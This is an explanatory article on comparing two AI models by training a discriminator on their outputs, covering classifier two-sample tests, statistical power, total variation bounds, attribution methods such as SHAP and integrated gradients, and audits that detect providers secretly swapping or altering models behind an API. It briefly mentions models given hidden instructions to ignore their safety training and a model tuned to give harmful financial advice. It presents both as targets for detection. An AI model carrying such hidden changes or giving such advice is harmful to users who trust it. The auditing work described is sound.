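# Explaining how two AI models differ by training a classifier on their outputs and reading its attributions

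## The discriminator: a classifier trained to tell two models apart

One way to compare two AI models is to give them the same prompts and train a classifier, called a discriminator, to tell which model wrote each answer. If the discriminator does well on answers it wasn't trained on, the two models must differ somehow. To find out how, researchers examine which words or pixels its output depended on. Two decades of theory support using a classifier to detect a difference, but there is much less theory behind interpreting the classifier to explain that difference.

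Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, ran such a comparison on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 chat models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They sent both models the same prompts, kept 11,000 answers from each, and trained a neural network on 10,000 from each. The network identified the right model for 99.3% of the remaining answers, compared with 50% for guessing.

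Sun and colleagues looked for characteristic phrases and found that GPT-4o favours "certainly" and "such as", while Claude favours "according to" and "based on". These phrases came from a second, much simpler classifier, which received only weighted counts of words and word pairs and had to choose among five models instead of two. The neural network that reached 99.3% accuracy may not have relied on the same phrases.

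These models are now old, but newer models still have distinct styles. Rudnicka (2026), in *Beyond "AI Language"*, gave six models from 2026 the same prompts and counted contractions such as "don't". The rate ranged from just over 1,200 per million words in one model to over 30,000 in another.

Such comparisons are useful in practice because developers change their models all the time. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, point out that a change meant to improve one skill can also affect tone or coherence, and that a fixed benchmark only measures what its designers thought to measure. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, make the same complaint and add that comparing outputs requires no access to a model's internals, so an outsider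 can do it with a closed commercial model.

### Distributions, samples and held-out accuracy

A chat model normally picks its words with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce many different answers, some likelier than others. The model's output distribution gives the probability of each possible answer when a prompt is drawn at random from a fixed set and the sampling settings are held constant. We write P for the first model's distribution and Q for the second's. If P(y | x) is the probability that the first model gives answer y to prompt x, then P(y) is the average of P(y | x) over the prompts in the set. Pope and colleagues define the distribution this way, separately for each group of related prompts.

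P therefore depends on the prompts as well as on the model. Both models have to get the same ones, because a discriminator that receives recipes from one model and contracts from the other will learn to tell cooking from law. And a difference that the prompts never bring out is not in P and Q at all. Kempf and colleagues ran into this with a model whose extra training had led it to assume, without being told, that its user was a woman. On 1,000 prompts from real conversations the assumption never surfaced in words, and neither of the two comparison methods they tried found it. (Their methods describe differences in plain language and do not use a discriminator, but a discriminator would have had the same outputs to work from.)

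The two-sample problem in statistics is to decide whether two sets of samples, here outputs from P and outputs from Q, could have come from a single distribution. The hypothesis under test is P = Q. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (Stolte, Kappenberg and colleagues, 2023) reviews 118 ways of comparing datasets and sorts them into ten classes, one of which relies on classifiers. Classical tests such as the t-test compare one number per item, so someone has to decide beforehand what to compute from each text, such as its length or its share of long words. A discriminator learns during training which features of the text to use.

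Each output from the first model is labelled 0 and each output from the second is labelled 1. The discriminator trains on a random subset of these outputs, and the rest are held out for testing. For any text, the trained discriminator estimates the probability that it came from the second model, and it predicts the second model if that estimate is above one half. Held-out accuracy is the share of held-out outputs that it assigns to the right model. Testing on held-out outputs is necessary because a large network can memorise its training examples and score perfectly on them even when P and Q are identical. Pope and colleagues, who use a similar split in their method, also keep all answers to one prompt on the same side of the split, since such answers tend to resemble each other.

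If P = Q, an output contains no information about which model produced it, so held-out accuracy should stay near 50%. Accuracy clearly above that is evidence that the models differ. A test based on this reasoning is called a classifier two-sample test, or C2ST.

Once the discriminator is trained, an attribution method takes one output and gives each part of it a number for its contribution to the discriminator's score. In an answer that opens with "Certainly!", the opening word might receive most of the score and the word "the" almost none. Two common methods are SHAP, which averages a word's effect over all the orders in which the words could be revealed, and saliency maps, which use the gradient of the score. Two methods can give the same word different numbers even when both are computed correctly. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) limits the term "attribution" to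 dividing up a single prediction. It distinguishes attribution from explanation, which is a broader category, and from causal effect, which is what would happen to the prediction if someone intervened on the feature. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) observe that the field has no agreed definition of attribution, and they give this as the reason there are so many competing methods.

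### Where the idea came from

The C2ST goes back to Friedman's 2003 conference paper, *On Multivariate Goodness–of–Fit and Two–Sample Testing*. Tests designed for one measurement per observation lose power quickly when each observation has many, because any finite sample is sparse in a high-dimensional space. Friedman proposed pooling the two samples, labeling each observation by its origin, and training a classifier to predict the label. The classifier gives each observation a single score, so the one-dimensional tests can be applied to the scores.

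Friedman saw little value in the test as an end in itself. It reduces a dataset of perhaps millions of bits to one bit, accept or reject, and he warned that such tests "will nearly always reject given enough data", since two distributions are hardly ever exactly equal. For two chat models from different companies, rejection is almost certain before anyone runs the test. Friedman wanted analysts to follow a rejection by going back to the data to work out *how* the samples differ. He wrote that decision trees suit this second job because they consist of simple inequalities that a person can read, whereas neural networks are unsuitable because they are black boxes. Later work has mostly ignored this distinction. Applying SHAP or a saliency map to a neural discriminator is an attempt to get around his objection.

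The idea spread slowly. *Machine learning and multivariate goodness of fit* (2016) reported that most nuclear and particle physicists still seemed unaware of it, though they routinely trained classifiers for other purposes. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) brought it to machine learning the same year in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, using held-out accuracy as the test statistic. They noted that neuroscientists already used it, and that generative adversarial networks, a kind of image generator, contain such a classifier, called the discriminator. The approach has held up well as a way of detecting differences. Gerber (2025), in a doctoral thesis, describes tests based on classifier accuracy as popular in practice and "provably near-optimal".

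### Reading a discriminator

Lopez-Paz and Oquab also claimed that a C2ST can show how P and Q differ, and they named three things to look at.

Accuracy, the percentage of outputs that the discriminator traces to the right source, is the easiest of these to interpret. Sun and colleagues got 99.3% for GPT-4o against Claude, but only 63.1% for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. With some 2,000 held-out answers, the p-value would be tiny in both cases and would hide the gap between them. However, accuracy does not show how the models differ.

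The discriminator also gives each held-out output a predicted probability. Outputs that score near 0 or 1 were easy to classify, while those near one half could have come from either source. Lopez-Paz and Oquab describe this as showing *where* two distributions differ. They trained a discriminator on samples from a normal distribution and a Student's t-distribution, which has a similar bell shape but heavier tails, after scaling both to the same mean and variance. A map of its predictions showed that the two differed most clearly at their peaks. With text, this approach gives the analyst a set of typical answers, but the analyst still has to work out what they have in common.

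Attribution builds on their remaining claim, that a C2ST is as interpretable as its classifier, so the features that matter most to the classifier explain how the distributions differ. They supported this with two examples, both using data that Jitkrittum, Szabó and colleagues had prepared for a different kind of two-sample test in *Interpretable Distribution Features with Maximum Testing Power* (2016).

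One dataset consisted of photographs of amateur actors, split into a sample of happy, neutral and surprised faces and a sample of afraid, angry and disgusted ones. The discriminator was a network with a single hidden layer of 20 units. Each unit has one weight per pixel, so its weights can be viewed as an image. Lopez-Paz and Oquab took the image for the unit that responded most to positive faces and subtracted the image for the unit that responded most to negative faces. The difference stood out at the eyebrows, the smile lines and the lips. They say this agrees with the earlier result of Jitkrittum and colleagues. The agreement is only partial, because Jitkrittum and colleagues listed the nose, the upper lip and the smile lines but not the eyebrows. Both lists look sensible, but there was no other way to check them because nobody knew in advance which parts of the face should stand out.

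The other dataset held papers from a machine-learning conference, each represented by weighted counts of its word stems. For papers on statistical learning theory, the strongest features included the stems *inequ*, *tight*, *norm* and *hilbert*. For papers on Bayesian inference, they included *infer*, *markov*, *graphic* and *carlo*. This is a somewhat better check than the faces because part of the true difference was known in advance, though Lopez-Paz and Oquab do not mention this. Jitkrittum and colleagues had sorted the papers by keywords in their titles, and the keywords for the Bayesian group included "inference", "markov", "graphical model" and "monte carlo". A paper with such a word in its title will normally repeat it in the text. The strongest features matched this known difference, but it was about as easy to find as a difference could be.

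Neither example used SHAP or a saliency map. Researchers can inspect the weights of a network this small directly, but this isn't feasible for the large language encoders now used as discriminators.

### What an explanation of the difference could mean

An explanation of how two models differ could cover which features the discriminator used, which features differ between the models, or which of those differences matter for the purpose at hand. These may not be the same features. Suppose one model opens nearly every answer with "Certainly" and also writes answers twice as long as the other's. A discriminator can classify almost every answer correctly from the opening word, so it may never learn to use length. An attribution that assigns nothing to length would then describe the discriminator correctly, but it would not show that the models write answers of equal length.

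*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) makes nearly the same distinction for attribution in general. When a bank's model rejects a loan application, the applicant wants to know why that particular model did so, however odd it may be, and a feature the model ignores should get no credit. A biologist who trains a model to find the genes behind a drug response wants credit to go to every gene that carries information. The model itself doesn't matter to her, since many others would fit the data equally well. Chen and colleagues tried two versions of the Shapley calculation on both problems, and each version did better on one. The version that did better on the genes can even credit a feature that the model never received as an input. It gave credit to body mass index in a model of five-year mortality trained without it, because body mass index is correlated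 with the features the model did use.

A discriminator is closer to the biologist's model than to the bank's, because nobody is going to deploy it and most people who train one want to learn about P and Q. Sometimes a researcher wants to learn about the discriminator itself, for example when they suspect it reached its accuracy through an uninteresting trick.

Anyone who knows which features to count can find which ones differ between two models' outputs without a discriminator. Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found tables in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's. This is a marginal difference, meaning that the feature's own distribution differs between the two models, regardless of what the other features do. People who read an attribution list as a description of two models usually take each entry to be a marginal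 difference.

Which differences matter depends on what the classifier is for. For a customer who suspects that a provider has secretly swapped one model for another, any difference is enough, so the classifier's accuracy alone may answer the question. An auditor needs to know what the difference is and whether it is important. Kempf and colleagues score the differences their methods find on how well they hold up on new prompts and, separately, on how interesting they are, reasoning that a superficial formatting difference is not much help to a practitioner even when it is real. In one test, they compared a small Qwen model with a copy trained further on risky financial advice. The copy did give harmful advice, and this difference always pointed to the right model when it appeared, but it appeared in only 3.4% of the held-out comparisons. The average answer also shrank from 496 tokens (words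 or pieces of words) to 68, so a discriminator could probably tell the two models apart very well by length alone. "The retrained model writes shorter answers" would then correctly describe both the discriminator and the models, but it would not help an auditor looking for dangerous advice.

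## What the discriminator's accuracy shows

If a discriminator classifies 53% of held-out outputs correctly, the two models may really differ, or the result may be due to chance. The classifier two-sample test (C2ST) estimates how often chance alone would produce an accuracy at least that high.

### From accuracy to a p-value

In Lopez-Paz and Oquab's test, the analyst labels an equal number of outputs from each model, splits them at random into two parts, trains the discriminator on one part and measures its accuracy on the other. The analyst then computes the p-value, which is the probability of an accuracy at least as high as the observed one if P = Q. If the p-value is below a significance level fixed in advance, usually 5%, the analyst rejects P = Q.

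If P = Q, the discriminator has a 1/2 chance of classifying each test output correctly, so the number it gets right out of n follows a binomial distribution. For large n, its accuracy is approximately normal with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n). With 1,000 test outputs, the standard deviation is about 1.6 percentage points, so an accuracy of 53% is 1.9 standard deviations above chance and has a p-value of about 0.03. At the 5% level, the analyst rejects P = Q for any accuracy above 52.6%. The calculation is the same for any type of output or discriminator.

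The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference that really exists. Suppose the discriminator's true accuracy, meaning the accuracy it would reach on an endless supply of new outputs, is 1/2 + ε. Lopez-Paz and Oquab show that the power is then approximately

Φ( (ε√n − z/2) / √(1/4 − ε²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is 1.645 for a test at the 5% level. For a true accuracy of 53% and 1,000 test outputs, the formula gives 60%. An analyst in this position would miss a real difference four times out of ten. Raising the power to 80% takes about 1,700 test outputs, and if the true accuracy is only 51% it takes about 15,500.

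The formula treats ε as given, but ε depends on how much data the discriminator was trained on, and outputs used for training can't also be used for testing. A flexible discriminator can detect subtler patterns but needs more training data, which leaves fewer outputs for the test. A simple one needs less training data but may miss the difference altogether.

The binomial calculation also assumes that outputs are independent, but comparisons of language models usually break this assumption because both models answer the same prompts. If each model answers each prompt once and the analyst splits the answers at random into training and test sets, many prompts will have the first model's answer in the training set and the second model's in the test set. When the only training example about sourdough came from the first model, a flexible discriminator may learn to attribute all texts about sourdough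 to that model. It will then misclassify the second model's sourdough answer, and its accuracy can fall below 50% even when the models are identical.

Shared prompts can also inflate accuracy. If each model gives nearly the same answer each time it gets a certain prompt, and the analyst collects several of these answers, the discriminator can memorise the wording and recognise it in the test set. The two models do differ on that prompt, but the accuracy overstates how well the discriminator would do on new prompts. Pope and colleagues prevent both problems by keeping all answers to a prompt on one side of the split. Chen and Lei (2026) do the same in a related setting in *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference*. They pair each input's real label with one simulated from the classifier they are evaluating, and they split the data by input so that the pair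 stays together.

### Accuracy as a lower bound on the difference

A p-value shows whether the models differ, but not by how much. One measure of how much is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two models give to any one set of texts. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for models that never produce the same text. If one model puts a table in 30% of its answers and the other in 10%, the distance is at least 0.2, and it is larger if some other set of texts separates the models better. Michel and Näf (2020), in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, point out that it is also the fraction of probability you would have to move to turn one model's distribution into the other's.

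This distance fixes the best accuracy that any discriminator could reach. A discriminator that knew P and Q exactly would assign each text y to the model more likely to write it, and it would be right with probability max(P(y), Q(y)) / (P(y) + Q(y)). With equally many outputs from each model, text y turns up with probability (P(y) + Q(y))/2. Multiplying the two and adding up over all texts gives half the sum of max(P(y), Q(y)), which works out to

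best accuracy = 1/2 + TV(P, Q)/2,

where TV is the total variation distance. Tao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance*, use this relation to measure how closely synthetic data resembles real data. Since no actual discriminator can beat the best one, its true accuracy gives a lower bound: the distance is at least twice the accuracy minus 1. The 99.3% that Sun and colleagues reached for GPT-4o against Claude implies a distance of about 0.99 or more, and their 63.1% for the two Qwen models implies at least 0.26.

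These figures ignore sampling error, which matters more when the accuracy is close to chance. Michel and Näf subtract a margin for it, which gives a lower bound that exceeds the true distance at most 5% of the time. In the example of 53% accuracy on 1,000 test outputs, if half the outputs come from each model and the discriminator does equally well on both halves, the estimated distance is 0.06 and the margin is about 0.052. The analyst can therefore reject P = Q, but can only be confident that the distance is at least about 0.008.

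A low accuracy, however, gives no upper limit on the distance. Tao and colleagues show that the bound falls short of the true distance by exactly twice the discriminator's excess error, which is its error minus the lowest possible error. A discriminator that receives only word counts will stay at 50% accuracy, however much data it gets, if the two models use the same words equally often but in a different order. Even a discriminator that could learn the difference may not have enough data to do so. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (Álvarez-Ayllón, Palomo-Duarte and Dodero, 2022) compared several tests on two normal distributions with 1,000 measurements per observation and different covariances. The tests based on neural networks needed larger samples than the others to detect the difference.

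Classifiers can miss real differences between language models too. Companies often quantise a model, storing its weights at lower precision to make it cheaper to run, and this slightly changes its outputs. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, left Sun and colleagues' classifier out of their main comparison because earlier work had reported that it fails to identify quantised models. An accuracy near 50% therefore means only that this discriminator, with this much training data, found no difference. Running the same procedure on two models with a known difference of the size that matters can make such a result more informative, because it shows whether the procedure would detect a difference that large.

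### What the discriminator's score estimates

Accuracy depends only on which side of one half each score falls, but the scores themselves contain more information. Let f(y) be the ideal discriminator's probability that text y came from the second model. With equally many outputs from each model, Bayes' theorem gives f(y) = Q(y) / (P(y) + Q(y)). The odds f(y) / (1 − f(y)) are then Q(y)/P(y), the density ratio, and taking logarithms gives

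logit f(y) = log Q(y) − log P(y).

A neural discriminator typically computes a logit, or log odds, and then converts it to a probability. For an ideal discriminator trained on equal numbers of samples from each model, the logit measures how much more likely the second model is than the first to write a given text. A probability of 0.9 means nine times as likely, and 0.99 means 99 times. Cai, Goggin and Jiang (2019) note in *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* that unequal sample sizes only multiply the odds by a known constant.

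Attribution methods can divide this logit among the words of a text. With an ideal discriminator, the logit would be a real property of the two models. A trained discriminator only estimates the density ratio, and high accuracy does not guarantee a good estimate. For example, if the correct probability for a text is 0.6 and the discriminator gives 0.99, it still picks the same model, so its accuracy is unchanged.

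### Tests that use more than accuracy

When P and Q are fully known, the Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that no test at a given significance level has more power than one based on the likelihood ratio. Cai and colleagues approximate that test by averaging the discriminator's log odds over one model's outputs. They get a p-value from a permutation test, repeatedly shuffling the labels and counting how often the shuffled data give an average at least as high as the real one.

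They compared the probability-based test with accuracy tests on two normal distributions with different means, using 100 observations from each and 100 measurements per observation. Whether the difference was in one measurement or spread thinly over all 100, each accuracy test had less power than the probability-based test with the same type of classifier. When the difference was in a single measurement, the probability-based test with a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) reached the theoretical limit. Their proof that the test is asymptotically the most powerful assumes that the estimated probabilities converge to the true ones everywhere, a condition they call "somewhat strong and artificial". The best type of classifier also varied between problems, and an analyst with a single dataset would not know in advance which to choose.

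Accuracy also wasted information in other comparisons. In *Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression* (2018), a test that used a linear classifier's estimated probabilities had about as much power as Hotelling's T², the standard test for a difference between the means of several measurements. Accuracy tests with the same classifier had less power. *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (2016) calls the accuracy test "remarkably inefficient" compared with Hotelling's and attributes this partly to the small number of values that accuracy can take. With 20 test outputs, for example, 14 right answers give a p-value of 0.058 and 15 give 0.021. A test at the 5% level therefore requires 15, which makes it stricter than intended. This matters in neuroscience, where samples are often small, but hardly matters with thousands of chatbot answers.

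Splitting the data between training and testing can still make a difference harder to detect. Álvarez-Ayllón and colleagues tested whether a catalogue of astronomical objects differed from a subset selected by brightness. With small samples, their own method, which needs no split, missed the difference much less often than classifier tests did. They suggest the split may be why. Chen and Lei reduce this loss by cross-fitting, which uses each part of the data in turn as the test set and trains the discriminator on the rest.

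Chen and Lei also replace accuracy with a rank statistic, the AUC. Among all pairs of held-out items with one from each sample, it is the share in which the item from the second sample gets the higher score. It is 0.5 when the scores carry no information and 1 when they separate the samples perfectly. The AUC needs no cutoff, and it depends only on the order of the scores, so overconfidence does not lower it if the discriminator ranks outputs correctly. For the best possible discriminator, the AUC exceeds 0.5 by between a quarter and a half of the total variation distance.

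When two models differ greatly, the choice of statistic hardly matters. Lopez-Paz and Oquab ran their accuracy test on five pairs of research fields from their collection of conference papers, with 138 to 394 test papers per pair. At a 1% significance level, it detected the difference in all 500 trials for each pair. The comparisons with Hotelling's test also favour that test, because they involve differences in means, which it was designed to find. An analyst who wants to confirm that GPT-4o and Claude write differently can therefore use accuracy. The choice matters more when the two models are similar, as versions before and after an update often are.

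### The case of a rare behaviour

Suppose that the two models are identical except that 0.5% of the second model's outputs are of a kind the first never produces, such as advice on hiding income from the tax office. The total variation distance is then 0.005, so no discriminator can be more than 50.25% accurate. With ε = 0.0025 in the power formula, 80% power requires about 247,000 test outputs.

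Even this number is optimistic. To reach 50.25%, the discriminator would have to assign every ordinary output to the first model because that model is very slightly more likely to write it. The ideal probability for these outputs is 0.499, and a discriminator trained on a realistic amount of data will not distinguish that from 0.5. If it recognises every rare output but guesses on the rest, its accuracy is 50.125% and the required number rises to nearly a million.

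Someone who already knew which behaviour to look for could count how often it occurs. In 2,000 outputs from each model, they should expect about ten cases from the second model and none from the first. If the behaviour were equally common in both, the chance that all ten would come from the second model would be about one in a thousand. The accuracy test uses the same outputs, but it combines the few that reveal the difference with thousands on which the classifier can only guess.

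Raising the discriminator's cutoff gives some of the benefit of counting a behaviour without having to name it. Michel and Näf demonstrate this with simulated data in which Q matches P except that 1% of its observations come from a shifted distribution. They applied a random forest to 10,000 observations from each. At the usual cutoff of one half, it assigned to Q 4,850 of the observations from Q and 4,879 of those from P, and a permutation test gave a p-value of 0.65. At a cutoff of 0.7, it assigned only 88 observations to Q, 75 from Q and 13 from P, and the p-value fell to 0.0009.

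Accuracy at the higher cutoff was still only 50.3%. With 20,000 observations, the normal approximation gives a p-value of about 0.19, so an analyst using the standard C2ST calculation would still have missed the difference. The permutation test detects it because it fixes the number of observations from each source, so the thousands of observations below the cutoff add no noise to the comparison.

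Trying many cutoffs and keeping the best result would produce false alarms. Michel and Näf therefore developed a method that searches over all cutoffs and corrects for the search when computing a lower bound on the distance. In this simulation their bound was positive, while a cutoff of one half gave a bound of zero. With text, a person could also read the few outputs that score above a high cutoff.

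### Detecting a changed model behind an API

Many customers use a language model through an API, which returns the model's answers without giving access to its weights. The provider could quantise the model, retrain it or swap it for another without telling anyone. Auditors have developed two-sample tests that can detect such changes from very few outputs, without training a discriminator.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) compares answers from an API with answers from a trusted copy of the model. The test measures how often two answers to the same prompt have the same token or character in the same position. If pairs of answers from the same source match more often than pairs from different sources, the two distributions must differ. The test statistic is a form of maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a standard measure of distance between distributions. In simulations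 with 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers per prompt from each source, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked versions of five models.

They then audited 31 API endpoints serving four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar per audit. Eleven endpoints returned a different distribution from the weights Meta released. Passing the test was weaker evidence that an endpoint matched those weights, because APIs often return plain text instead of tokens, which makes the comparison harder. In simulations with plain text, the test detected an 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B only 7% of the time.

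Zhu and colleagues designed their rank-based uniformity test to be hard for a dishonest provider to detect. It sends each prompt to the API only once, and the prompts come from real conversations. For each prompt, the auditor also generates 100 answers from a trusted local copy of the model, scores all 101 answers by how unexpected their tokens are given the local copy's predictions, and notes where the API's answer ranks. If the models are the same, the API's answer is equally likely to take any rank, so the ranks from 100 prompts should be spread evenly. The auditor checks this with a standard test of uniformity.

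Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that send anything from none to all of their traffic to a substitute model, and averaged each test's power over that range. The rank-based test averaged between 0.39 and 0.64 for 4-bit versions of three models, compared with 0.21 to 0.63 for the MMD test with the same number of API calls. Hidden instructions that made a model ignore its safety training were easier to detect, with average power of 0.86 to 0.90. For 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, the average was about 0.05, no better than the false-alarm rate.

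Neither test identifies what changed. Gao and colleagues retrained a Llama model on computer code and could detect the change from its continuations of Wikipedia passages, which have little to do with code. To find out how one provider's model differed from Meta's, they read samples from both and suggested that the provider's answers were less varied. Zhu and colleagues tested a Mistral model on Hugging Face's inference service. The MMD test flagged it in every trial, while the rank-based test flagged it in only 19%. They traced the discrepancy to a single space that the service left off the start of each answer. After they restored the space, the MMD test flagged the model in only 21% of trials.

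## How attributions are computed on a discriminator

A discriminator's logit for a text is positive when the text looks more like the second model's. Most attribution methods compare this logit with the one the text would get if a word were absent. The discriminator can't score a text with a gap in it, so each method has to choose how to represent the absence, for example by deleting the word, replacing it with a different one, or averaging over what other outputs contain. The methods differ mainly in this choice, which can change the attributions a good deal.

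### Coefficients of a linear discriminator

A linear discriminator on word counts needs no separate attribution method. Its logit is

logit = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …,

where xⱼ is the number of times word j occurs in the text, wⱼ is that word's coefficient and b is a constant. Each occurrence of the word adds wⱼ to the logit, whatever else the text contains, so wⱼxⱼ is the word's contribution compared with a text that lacks it. The phrases that Sun and colleagues reported for GPT-4o and Claude came from weighted counts of this kind.

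A word's contribution depends on its count as well as its coefficient. A word with a coefficient of 0.1 that occurs 20 times in an answer adds more than a word with a coefficient of 1 that occurs once. A word that both models use equally often can also get a large coefficient, because it cancels noise in another feature (statisticians call this a suppressor variable).

Coefficients can also mislead when the true relationship isn't linear. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, simulated an outcome that depended only on age and body mass index. As they made the dependence on body mass index more curved, a linear classifier gave more weight to features unrelated to the outcome.

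### Gradients

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, extended the idea of coefficients to neural networks that classify images. A network's score S is not linear, but close to a particular image I₀ it is almost linear:

S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀.

The gradient w has one entry per pixel for a greyscale image and three for a colour image. The size of each entry shows how strongly the score reacts to a slight change in that pixel. For colour images, Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest of the three. Plotting these sizes gives a saliency map, an image with the same dimensions as the input in which the brightest pixels have the largest gradients. Computing it takes a single backward pass through the network.

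A word can't be changed slightly, so for text, researchers take the gradient with respect to the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network, and reduce the result to one number. They can use the length of the gradient vector, but it is never negative, so it does not show which model the word is evidence for. Multiplying the gradient by the embedding, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives a number that can be positive or negative.

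A plain gradient has no baseline and measures sensitivity to small changes, so it can be zero for a feature that matters a lot. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though changing the input from 2 to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Similarly, if three stock phrases are enough to make a discriminator certain which model wrote an answer, the gradient for each phrase may be close to zero in an answer that contains four.

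Their solution, called integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The attributions then sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Using 20 to 300 steps usually approximates the integral to within 5%, and Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the attributions sum to approximately F(x) − F(x′). *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) replaces the straight line with another path.

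For images, the baseline is usually an all-black image. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues set every embedding to zero. No real text has all-zero embeddings, but they argue that this baseline works because training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings. They tried it on a classifier that sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for. The words "how many" got high attributions for numeric questions, as expected, but the name "charles" also got a high attribution for yes/no questions.

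They also recommend a baseline with a neutral score, which for a discriminator means a logit near 0. The analyst has to check this, because nothing in training makes a discriminator neutral about an input unlike any it has seen. The formula also gives zero attribution to any feature that equals its baseline value. With a black baseline, pure black pixels therefore get zero attribution even if two image generators differ in how dark they make shadows.

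### Deleting words

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, needs no gradients and works with any classifier. It makes thousands of copies of a text, deletes a random selection of words from each, and records the classifier's prediction for every copy. It then fits a small linear model g that predicts these results from the words that remain, by minimising

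Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²,

where f(z) is the classifier's prediction for copy z and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as the copy gets less like the original. The analyst limits g to a fixed number of words, such as ten, and the output is a list of those words with a signed weight for each. "Absent" here means deleted, and deleting a word removes all its occurrences. For an image, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead. This representation can't express every difference. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if a classifier recognises retro photographs by their sepia tone, no selection of patches will explain it.

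One of the LIME test cases was close to a discriminator. It used a classifier trained to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, which reached 94% held-out accuracy. For one post, LIME gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The classifier had found a real but uninteresting difference between the two samples.

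### SHAP by hand

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took their method, SHAP, from game theory, where Shapley values divide a payoff among players who earned it together. The attribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where M is the number of features and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the average logit when we know only the features in S. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The formula therefore reveals the features one at a time, notes how much the average logit moves when i appears, and averages this over all orders.

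Suppose a discriminator's logit is −1.5 + 2A + B + AB, where A is 1 if the output contains the word "certainly" and B is 1 if it contains bold text. Each feature appears in half the outputs, independently of the other. The average logit is −1.5 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.25. An output with both features has a logit of 2.5, and the Shapley values divide the difference of 2.25 between the two features.

If we know only that the output contains "certainly", its logit is 2.5 with bold text and 0.5 without it, for an average of 1.5. If we know only that it contains bold text, its logit is 2.5 with "certainly" and −0.5 without it, for an average of 1. Revealing "certainly" first raises the average from 0.25 to 1.5, a gain of 1.25, and revealing the bold text then adds 1. In the opposite order, the bold text adds 0.75 and "certainly" adds 1.5. Averaging the two orders gives 1.375 for "certainly" and 0.875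 for bold text, which sum to 2.25.

Lundberg and Lee show that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions at once. The attributions must add up to the score minus the baseline, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's attribution must not fall if the classifier changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every context. These conditions determine how to divide the credit for a given v, but not which v to use. The table shows how the attributions for the same output change under other choices, treating A and B as continuous where a method needs a gradient.

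| Method | What "absent" means | "certainly" | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | No baseline, only a slight change | 3 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | Both features go to 0 together | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| LIME with equal weights | Deleted from the output | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| SHAP with deletion | Deleted from the output | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| SHAP with averaging | Averaged over all outputs | 1.375 | 0.875 |

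The gradient values sum to 5, although deleting both features would lower the logit by only 4, because both values include the full AB term. LIME usually gives more weight to copies close to the original, which would move its values towards 3 and 2. Both versions of SHAP are correct, and they differ because one compares the output with that of a text that has neither feature and the other compares it with the average output. Integrated gradients and SHAP with deletion agree here, but not in general. For example, if a function returns the minimum of two inputs, the inputs are 1 and 3, and the baseline is 0, integrated gradients attribute the whole output to the smaller input, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

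With real text, deleting words leaves broken sentences unlike anything in the discriminator's training data. The blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* describes replacing a word instead, for example swapping one place name for another. This keeps the sentence plausible, but the attribution then compares one place with another rather than with nothing. Averaging has a similar problem when features tend to occur together. Software often fills in missing features as if they were independent of the known ones, and accounting for the correlation instead can change which features get credit.

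The number of sets S doubles with every feature, so computing exact Shapley values for each word of a 300-word answer is impractical when the discriminator is a neural network. Approximations use a sample of the sets, and according to *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* they need at least a couple hundred calls to the discriminator for each text. Analysts can reduce the computation by treating a phrase or sentence as one feature. For discriminators built from decision trees, Lundberg and colleagues found a much faster algorithm that gives exact values.

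The analyst must also decide whether to explain the logit or the probability. In the example, the Shapley values for the probability are 0.26 for "certainly" and 0.14 for bold text, so "certainly" gets nearly twice as much credit, compared with about 1.6 times as much for the logit. With more features, even the ranking can change, as *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows for a tree-based model.

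### From single outputs to a claim about two models

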